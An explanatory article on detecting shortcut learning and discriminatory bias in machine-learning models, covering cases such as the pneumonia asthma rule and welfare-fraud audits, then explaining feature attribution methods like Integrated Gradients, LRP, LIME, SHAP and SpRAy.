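# Detecting shortcut learning and bias in deployed models with explanations and group comparisons

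## Shortcuts, proxies and unequal outcomes

A machine-learning model that screens job applicants, reads X-rays or ranks welfare recipients for fraud checks can have faults that its overall accuracy does not reveal. It may reach the right answers by relying on something unrelated to the task, such as a mark that one hospital leaves on its scans. It may also treat men and women, or people of different ethnic origin, differently, even if its inputs don't include sex or ethnicity. Researchers, journalists and regulators look for these faults mainly with explanation methods, which trace a model's output back to the inputs that drive it, and group comparisons, which measure how its decisions and mistakes differ across demographic groups.

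### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project at several institutions to find out whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is also safer for patients in no great danger.

The researchers trained their models on records of past patients. Each record listed facts about the patient (age, heart rate, laboratory results, any history of asthma) and a label, either "died" or "survived". A classifier is a model that learns from such labelled cases to sort new ones. A neural network, the most accurate kind in this project, starts with arbitrary numerical settings. A training procedure repeatedly compares its predictions with the labels and adjusts the settings to reduce the errors. The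 researchers don't specify which facts matter or why, so the network can come to rely on anything in the record that helps predict the label. They then test it on held-out records, which they kept back from training, to check whether it has merely memorised its cases.

The neural networks did best on this test. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weight for each fact about a patient. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

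Another system in the project learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the patient records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending asthmatics home because of this rule would have deprived them of the treatment that kept them alive.

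The project team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up this pattern, the neural networks surely had too. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by dropping that input or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because nobody could read them to find out what else needed fixing. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example: if pregnant women also receive aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk, and there would be no readable rule in which to notice the error. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but a person could see the weight and change it.

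Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a type of model that learns a separate risk curve for each fact, plus a few for pairs of facts, so a doctor can inspect the curves one at a time. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than every other method they tried, and again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. They suspect the cause was the same as for asthma, that these patients received earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can correct such a model by deleting or redrawing the misleading curve.

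Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves rest on correlation, so a readable curve does not establish what asthma does to people. They also warn that adding or removing an input and retraining would change some of the other curves. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), adding one missing variable that is highly correlated with asthma would probably reverse the asthma effect, so that asthma raised the risk. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the care they actually get. It needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on that care.

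### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

The held-out patients in the pneumonia study came from the same dataset as the training patients and were treated under the same hospital practice, so the asthmatics among them had also gone to intensive care. The dangerous rule therefore improved the model's accuracy on the test set, and deleting it would, if anything, have lowered that accuracy slightly.

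In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated the problem by training a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task using at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. All three rules give the right answers on held-out pictures with the same layout, so scores on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned position, and its performance dropped to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape.

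A classifier for real pneumonia scans failed in the same way. It did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appears on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. A larger dataset may not fix this, since Geirhos and colleagues point out that big datasets usually contain many such shortcuts too. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, January 2026), a review, still lists splitting training and test data from the same source among the causes, because both sets then share the same biases. Testing on data that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, but someone has to think of the right difference.

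### Shortcuts, confounders and proxies

Geirhos and colleagues proposed the term "shortcut learning" for a family of failures that researchers had studied under separate names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's faces). They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

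*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms more exactly. In slightly simplified notation, let *y* be the label, let *R* be the set of inputs relevant to solving the task as intended, and let *c*(*f*, *y*), a number from 0 to 1, measure how strongly an input *f* correlates with the label. A correlation *c*(*f*, *y*) is spurious if *f* lies outside *R*. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Whether a correlation is spurious does not depend on its strength, so a cue that matches the label in every case can still be spurious.

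Their running example is a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear over water more often, so the link between background and label exists in the world as well as in the dataset. If a photographer's signature appeared on all the waterbird pictures and none of the others, the link between signature and label would come from how people collected the data. A model can learn a shortcut from either kind of link.

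The weak point of the definition, or at least the part that requires judgement, is *R*, because the data don't determine which inputs are relevant. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious. Similarly, the insurer and the doctor in Caruana's example disagree about asthma because their tasks differ.

A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. On one reading of the bird example, a bird's characteristics determine both its habitat and its category, which produces the correlation between background and label. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading cue itself, but Steinmann and colleagues recommend against that. The asthma case shows why the distinction is useful, because it needs no confounder. Asthma leads to intensive care, and intensive care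 leads to survival. Predicting the end of such a chain from its beginning works until somebody intervenes in the middle, for example by sending asthmatics home. Asthma is also an unusual shortcut because a doctor would want the model to take it into account, but as a factor that raises risk, not one that lowers it.

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, for which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. The list varies between laws. The Dutch General Equal Treatment Act, for example, covers race, gender, nationality, sexual orientation and marital status, and prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination.

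A model can discriminate indirectly through a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined a model that the city of Rotterdam used to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Several of the model's inputs were about language, including how well people spoke Dutch, and the reporters considered these the strongest proxy for ethnicity in the model. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights has concluded that selecting people as high risk by language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

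### Three things called bias

All of this is called bias, a word that Steinmann and colleagues find hard to define exactly because people use it in so many contexts. It covers at least three separate things: reliance on an irrelevant cue, reliance on a protected attribute or its proxy, and a difference in outcomes between groups. Any one can occur without the other two, as some invented cases show.

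An X-ray classifier that recognises the metal token is using a shortcut. If the hospitals involved serve the same mix of people, the token carries no information about anyone's sex or race, and the model flags every group equally often. When it fails at a new hospital, it fails equally for all groups.

Suppose that men with some illness die more often than women with the same test results, and that a model gives men higher risk scores for this reason. Sex is then a relevant input, not a shortcut. Suppose also that at a hospital that uses the model, the women are older on average, and their age raises their scores by the same amount. The hospital admits 20 per cent of each sex, so comparing admission rates shows no difference. Yet two patients who differ only in sex get different scores, so the model relies on a protected attribute.

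As an example of an outcome gap without a shortcut or proxy, suppose a model ranks patients by a blood test of kidney function, at a hospital where one ethnic group has more kidney disease. It admits 30 per cent of that group and 20 per cent of the other. The test measures something relevant to the task, but a critic could still call it a proxy, because any input whose values differ between groups carries some information about group membership. The best reply is that the test also predicts death among members of the same group, where membership cannot explain the prediction. That reply is less convincing for an input like a postcode, and people disagree about where to draw the line.

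Shortcuts, proxies and unequal outcomes often occur together in practice. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon developed to pick strong candidates from their résumés. It was trained on past human decisions, in which gender was a strong predictor. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from, for instance, the names of women's colleges. The college name was both a shortcut and a proxy, and the tool favored men. Still, evidence for one kind of bias is not evidence for another. A model proven to ignore sex may still use proxies or produce unequal outcomes, and equal selection rates don't rule out heavy reliance on sex.

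### What an auditor can get hold of

An outsider's level of access determines which of these faults they can detect. An auditor may have only a record of past decisions, may be able to query the model (submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs), or may have access to the model's internals. Query access is usually called black-box and access to internals white-box, but some authors also use "black-box" when the auditor sees only a sample of past inputs and outputs. This looser usage hides a large difference, because only an auditor who can choose the inputs can run an experiment.

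If a record of a model's decisions includes each person's group, an auditor can compare how often the model selects people from each group. If it also includes what turned out to be true, the auditor can compare errors. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes an audit of this kind. The reporters obtained 6,129 cases that Sweden's social insurance agency had investigated in 2017, all involving a benefit for parents who stay at home with sick children. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were chosen at random. The model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, although in the random cases women made no more mistakes in their applications than men did. The agency refused to release the code or the list of inputs, so the reporters could measure the gap but could not tell whether the model used gender, a proxy for it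 or something else. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency has since discontinued the model, after the country's data protection authority began to intervene in June 2025.

When records are few, an audit can even get the direction of a gap between groups wrong. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending and flags Black people more often than white people, by 7 percentage points. The gap appeared reversed in more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people and in a quarter of samples of 500. Some laws nonetheless allow audits to rely on records. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its rules call for historical data unless there is too little to give a statistically significant result.

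**The ability to query the model** also lets an auditor run paired tests, submitting two inputs that differ in one respect and comparing the decisions. The auditor can also use some methods of scoring each input's contribution and test the model on data from a new source, which is how the hospital shortcut was discovered. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare querying a model to crash-testing a car and argue that auditors should always have at least this much access, partly because the same training data or training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so only the finished model provides firm evidence about itself. Some systems return only a yes or no, while others return the underlying score, which contains more information, as *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes.

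**The model's internals** let an auditor read a risk curve like the one for asthma, compute how sensitive the output is to each input, or search a neural network's intermediate calculations for a concept such as gender. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that internals and development documents together allow far more scrutiny than queries alone. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) provides some evidence for this from language models. On credit-scoring and judicial tasks, tests on the internals indicated substantial bias in most models, while swapping gender words in the input often suggested little. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that full access tends to stay with a company's own teams.

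Rotterdam is an exception, because Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file and the code after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. The city withheld the training data on privacy grounds, but the source code of charts it later sent turned out to contain that data. The reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and to female in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference between a person's two scores could come only from the gender input, so the test separates reliance on gender from a gap in average scores. The ability to query the model would have been enough for this test, given suitable records to submit. The city did not hand over figures on the model's accuracy for each group, so the reporters could show that the model gave women higher risk scores but could not check whether investigators had found more fraud among women. In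 Sweden, the reporters did not have the model, but they had the results of the investigations and could compare wrongful flags. A woman who had made no mistake was more than 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a man who had made none.

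## How feature attribution assigns credit to inputs

The reporters who tested Rotterdam's model already suspected gender, so they could change that one input and compare the scores. Feature attribution helps when an auditor does not yet know which input to suspect. An attribution method takes a trained model and a single case, such as one loan applicant, and gives each input a number for its contribution to the model's output in that case. The number is positive if the input raised the output and negative if it lowered it. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and the numbers form an attribution map that people can lay over the image.

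Linear models are the easy case. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*f*(*x*) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

In a linear model, the contribution of input *i* appears to be *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, its weight times its value. In a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so the output isn't already a sum of separate contributions. Attribution methods construct such a sum in different ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed these methods and concluded that none is free of assumptions. A set of scores therefore means little to someone who doesn't know what the method assumed.

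### Input gradients

The gradient ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when somebody nudges input *i* slightly and leaves the other inputs alone. Developers train neural networks with gradients, so standard software can compute them for all inputs at once, in a single backward pass through the network. Two simple scores use them directly (φ, the Greek letter phi, is the usual symbol for an attribution score):

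φᵢ = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ  or  φᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ

In a linear model the gradient is the weight *w*ᵢ, so the second version gives back the contributions above.

Gradients can miss important inputs because they only describe the effect of tiny changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with one input, whose output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero and the input gets no credit, although it is the only reason that the output is 1 rather than 0. When a classifier assigns almost all its probability to one answer, its output can be similarly flat, and its most important inputs may then get the smallest scores.

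### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline *x*′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For images they suggest a completely black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, computes the gradient at every point on the way, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average for each input by the distance that input has moved:

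φᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the plateau example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property known as completeness. Each small step along the path changes the output by the sum, over the inputs, of gradient times step. Adding up these changes along the whole path gives the total change in the output, and each input's share of that total is its score. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, and they advise users to check that the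 scores add up correctly and to take more steps if they don't.

Sarpong and Commey work through the example *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of (0, 0). At the point α on the path, both inputs equal α. The gradient for *x*₁ is the value of *x*₂, so it is also α, and its average along the path is ½. The same is true for *x*₂. Each input gets half the credit, which seems fair because neither would have any effect without the other.

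A curved path between the same two points would also give scores that add up to the same total, but it might divide that total differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have the same values.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has no path. It starts from the output of a neural network, treats that number as a quantity of "relevance", and passes it backwards layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. At every neuron *j*, the method divides the relevance *R*ⱼ among the neurons that feed into *j*, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

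*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *x*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

where *x*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to *j*. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) calls this kind of step a local redistribution rule. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

A toy network has two inputs, both equal to 1. One hidden neuron computes *h*₁ = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 3, another computes *h*₂ = *x*₂ = 1, and the output is *h*₁ − *h*₂ = 2. *h*₁ contributes 3 to the output and *h*₂ contributes −1, so these are their relevances. *h*₁ then passes 1 to *x*₁ and 2 to *x*₂, while *h*₂ passes its −1 to *x*₂, so each input ends up with a relevance of 1.

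The denominator in this rule can come close to zero, which makes the scores extremely large, so practitioners often use other rules. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a family of rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. The simplest of these ignores the negative contributions. In the toy network, it assigns the whole relevance of 2 to *h*₁, then divides it into 2/3 for *x*₁ and 4/3 for *x*₂.

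This result is odd because the network only computes *x*₁ + *x*₂. If a network added the inputs directly, either rule would give each input a score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with the same output for every possible input should get the same scores, which LRP does not guarantee. Sarpong and Commey consider LRP to meet this requirement when used with the standard rules and certain architectures. The toy example suggests how both could be right, since the basic rule gave each input a score of 1 however the network was arranged inside. Still, chance in training can determine which of several equivalent arrangements a network ends up with, and an auditor would not want the scores to depend on that.

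LRP also needs rules for every kind of operation in a network, and researchers are still developing them. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes a version of LRP that uses the record of operations deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients.

### LIME

Gradients and LRP require access to the model's internals. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", only requires the ability to query the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that even a complicated model may behave almost linearly close to one particular case. The procedure is:

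1. Break the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture.
2. Make many altered copies by removing random parts (deleting words, greying out patches) and run the model on each copy *z*.
3. Give each copy a weight for its closeness to the original, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is a measure of distance and σ determines how quickly the weight falls off.
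4. Fit a linear model *g* to the results, using only a few of the parts, so as to minimise Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², where *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts are present.

The weights of the fitted linear model are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The scores revealed a shortcut that held-out accuracy had hidden. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class.

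The parts chosen in the first step limit what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the cue isn't in any particular patch. The model may also be far from linear even near the input being explained. The user can check this by measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies, and a poor fit is a reason to distrust the scores.

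### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants, given what every possible subset of them could have earned on its own. In feature attribution, the participants are the features and the proceeds are the model's output.

Suppose a loan model's expected output is 0.50 when none of the applicant's features are known. It is 0.60 when only income is known, 0.70 when only postcode is known, and 0.90 when both are known. The two features together therefore add 0.40. How much each one adds depends on whether it is revealed first or second, so the Shapley value averages its contribution over both orders.

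| Order | Added by income | Added by postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Income gets 0.15 and postcode 0.25, which together make 0.40. For *d* features, let *v*(*S*) be the expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known. The general formula is

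φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The second bracket is what feature *i* adds to the set. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. In the loan example it is ½ both times.

Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total; features with interchangeable roles get equal scores; a feature that never adds anything gets zero; and if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. This uniqueness is the main argument for Shapley values, but it holds only for a given *v*, and choosing *v* is the difficult part.

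Another difficulty is the amount of computation. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so the pneumonia dataset with its 46 facts per patient would require about 70 trillion values of *v*. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), a framework with several cheaper ways of estimating the same quantity. The best-known, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a different weighting. A set with *k* of the *d* features known gets the weight

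π = (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of sets of that size. For *k* = 0 and *k* = *d* the weight is infinite, which means that the linear model must match those two outputs exactly.

In the loan example, the fit must start at 0.50 and end at 0.90, so the two scores must sum to 0.40. On their own, income and postcode raised the output by only 0.10 and 0.20, which leaves 0.10 over. Because the two single-feature sets have equal weight, splitting the remainder equally gives the smallest squared error, and the scores are again 0.15 and 0.25. With many features, Kernel SHAP approximates the scores by running the regression on a random sample of sets. For collections of decision trees, another algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes exact values quickly.

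Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. For a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the actual input. The Shapley value is ½ for each input, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, acknowledge that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

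### The baseline and the class explained

Users of these methods have to make choices before computing scores, such as which baseline to compare the input with, and these choices can reverse the result. Suppose a linear loan model adds 0.01 to its output for every thousand euros of income, and the applicant earns 40,000. Income contributes +0.10 compared with a baseline of 30,000, but −0.10 compared with 50,000. Both scores are correct because they compare the applicant with different incomes. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from ½ each to 0 and 1, since only the second input now differs from the baseline.

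With images, the choice of baseline can hide a shortcut. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. An auditor looking for a dark mark on a scan would need a different baseline, such as a blurred copy of the image or an average over many real ones.

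The user also has to choose which output to explain. LIME, for instance, produces a separate explanation for each class. The choice matters a lot when there are more than two classes, but hardly at all when there are only two and their probabilities sum to 1, because the scores for one class are then those for the other with the signs reversed. In a model with more classes, a patch of grey fur might raise the outputs for both "wolf" and "husky". The patch would get a high score for "wolf", but it would not explain why the model preferred "wolf" to "husky". To explain that preference, the user has to explain the difference between the two outputs. With Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, the user can do this by subtracting the "husky" scores from the "wolf" scores.

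### Filling in missing features

The loan example took for granted that a model has an expected output when only income is known. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so something has to go in the gap. One option is to fill it with values from other people in the data, whatever their income. This is independent filling-in (the literature also says "marginal" or "interventional"). The alternative is conditional filling-in, which uses only values that go together with the known ones, here the postcodes of people with that income. In symbols, where *X* is a random person from the data, *x* the applicant, and *X*ᵣ the random person's values for the features outside *S*:

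independent: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ)]

conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ]

The two agree if the features are unrelated. To see what happens when they are related, suppose a model uses income and ignores postcode. It outputs 0.90 for a high income and 0.10 for a low one. Half the population lives in the north of the city, where 90 per cent have high incomes, and half in the south, where 10 per cent do. The applicant has a high income and lives in the north.

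| | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only income known | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only postcode known | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Both known | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score for income | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Score for postcode | 0 | 0.16 |

The difference comes from the third row. Among people in the north, the average output is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.82, so knowing the postcode helps predict the model's output. Conditional filling-in therefore gives credit to the postcode, even though the model never uses it.

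Independent filling-in avoids this but creates combinations that don't exist, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years at the same employer. The training data included no such people, so the model's output for them may be more or less arbitrary, yet it counts toward the average like any other output. According to Sarpong and Commey, specialists disagree about which problem is worse. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent filling-in for almost every purpose, whereas Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional filling-in for work on financial risk because of the unrealistic combinations that independent filling-in creates.

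The name "SHAP" does not specify whether missing features are filled in conditionally on the known ones or independently of them. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, then approximated them by assuming that features are independent to make the computation manageable. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) still gives the conditional definition, while Sarpong and Commey describe independent filling-in as Kernel SHAP's default and note that TreeSHAP offers a version of each. Independent filling-in seems better for an auditor who wants to know what a model relies on, because an input the model ignores always gets zero, but the auditor should still check for impossible combinations of feature values.

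### What a score means

With independent filling-in, a non-zero score means that changing the feature alone would change the model's output, for at least some values. A zero score is weaker evidence, because plateaus and black pixels can produce one even for a feature that matters.

Income's score of 0.15 in the loan example is an average of its effect on the output across situations in which the model has more or less information about this applicant. The score therefore doesn't indicate what a pay rise would do. It also differs from the effect of hiding the income figure, which would lower the output by 0.20, from 0.90 to 0.70.

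A score also doesn't show that the feature causes the outcome in the world. An attribution method applied to the pneumonia networks would presumably have given asthma a negative score for risk of death. That score would have described the networks accurately, but using it as medical advice would have been dangerous. Sarpong and Commey find such causal readings in published applied work and note that no standard method supports them without strong further assumptions about how the data arose.

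### Suppressor variables

A high-scoring feature may be a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the outcome by itself but helps the model use another input that does. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to correct the reading.

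A made-up example shows the effect. Let *z* be +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, in equal numbers. Let the blood-pressure reading be *z* + *a*, where *a* is the effect of age: −2 for the young, 0 for the middle-aged and +2 for the old. Each age group makes up a third of both the ill and the healthy. A model that subtracts *a* from the reading recovers *z* perfectly. A model given only the reading can be right for at most two thirds of patients, because readings of 1 and −1 are as common among the ill as among the healthy. A model given only age can do no better than chance.

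Now take a healthy old patient, with a reading of 1 and an age shift of 2. The model's output is 1 − 2 = −1, which is correct. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, LRP with the basic rule and SHAP with independent filling-in all give the reading +1 and age −2. Age gets the score with the larger magnitude, even though it contains no information about who is ill. Conditional filling-in doesn't solve the problem, because it gives each input −0.5.

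In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a more general problem of this type, in which the two inputs share correlated noise. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and both forms of SHAP gave the suppressor a non-zero score, and the suppressor's weight in the best linear model could be more than twice that of the informative input. Even simple, readable models have this problem, because the weights themselves are misleading. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) likewise warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that reading a linear model's weights as contributions assumes uncorrelated inputs.

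It is unclear whether such a model "uses" age. When a patient gets older, the reading and the age shift rise together and the output stays the same. Attribution scores instead describe what happens when someone edits the age field but leaves the reading alone, which does change the output.

A watermark that appears at random on pictures of every class can't be a shortcut, because it doesn't predict the label. But a model may still detect the watermark in order to subtract it from the pixels underneath, and an attribution map would then highlight it just as it would highlight a real shortcut. *Feature salience* by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) describes an experiment in which maps highlighted a watermark almost regardless of what the model had learned about it. Similarly, a high score on a protected attribute may mean that the model bases its predictions on the attribute, or that it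 uses the attribute only to correct for its effect on other inputs.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that a method is unfit for diagnosing models unless a non-zero score guarantees a statistical link between feature and target. That seems too strict for an auditor who wants to know whether editing an input would change a decision, because age's score of −2 correctly indicates that the model uses age. Some methods do meet their condition on this example. One, called Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which gives 1 for the reading and 0 for age. But Pattern would also credit postcode in the loan model that ignores postcodes, because postcode and output are correlated there. An auditor who has the training data can compute attribution scores and then check separately whether each high-scoring input is associated with the label. Wilming and colleagues note that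 real suppressors may not always be perfectly uncorrelated with the target, and they concede that when one carries a little information about it, the correct score is not exactly clear.

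## From single explanations to patterns across a dataset

An attribution map explains one prediction, so it can only highlight a cue that is present in that picture. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a model with a shortcut can still produce sensible-looking maps for pictures that lack the cue. If a watermark appears on a fifth of the pictures in a class, there is an 11 per cent chance that ten pictures chosen at random all lack it. If it appears on one picture in a hundred, an auditor who looks at a hundred random maps still has a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

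A map also shows where the model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. A colour cast and a background texture can cover the same pixels, and an auditor can't tell from the map which one the model used. Some cues are also invisible to people. For example, neural networks can classify sex and race from brain scans, although clinicians generally can't say which features the networks could be using. Researchers have therefore developed methods that summarise many explanations. These methods differ a lot in how much the auditor has to suspect beforehand.

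### Clustering attribution maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which requires no prior suspicion. It works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map with LRP for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, for instance with exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²/2σ²), where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the two maps, and treat the maps as a network in which similar ones have strong links.
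4. Split this network into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them, and show the groups to a person.

The third step yields a matrix whose eigenvalues indicate how many groups there are. If the network had *k* completely separate parts, exactly *k* eigenvalues would be zero, so a large jump after the first few small eigenvalues suggests well-separated groups. Ideally, each group corresponds to one strategy the model uses.

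In the best-known example, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older type of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The classifier recognised horses well, but for some horse pictures the map concentrated on a copyright watermark in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this mark, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut it out, the model's "horse" output weakened considerably, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the map, because Clark and colleagues found that maps can also highlight watermarks that aren't shortcuts.

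The researchers first saw the watermark in individual maps, and SpRAy then recovered it by sorting the horse pictures into four groups: horses with riders, watermarks on upright pictures, watermarks on wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. SpRAy also revealed a new shortcut in a neural network trained on the same photographs. The network only accepted square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use this padding. People had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

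An auditor still has to judge which of the groups SpRAy finds are shortcuts. A watermark is clearly irrelevant to whether a picture shows a horse, but hurdles are harder to judge. An extension described in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scores how cleanly the groups separate, which helps the auditor decide which classes to look at first. A high score doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut. Ships, for example, may form separate groups because the model recognises some by their sails and others by the wheelhouse.

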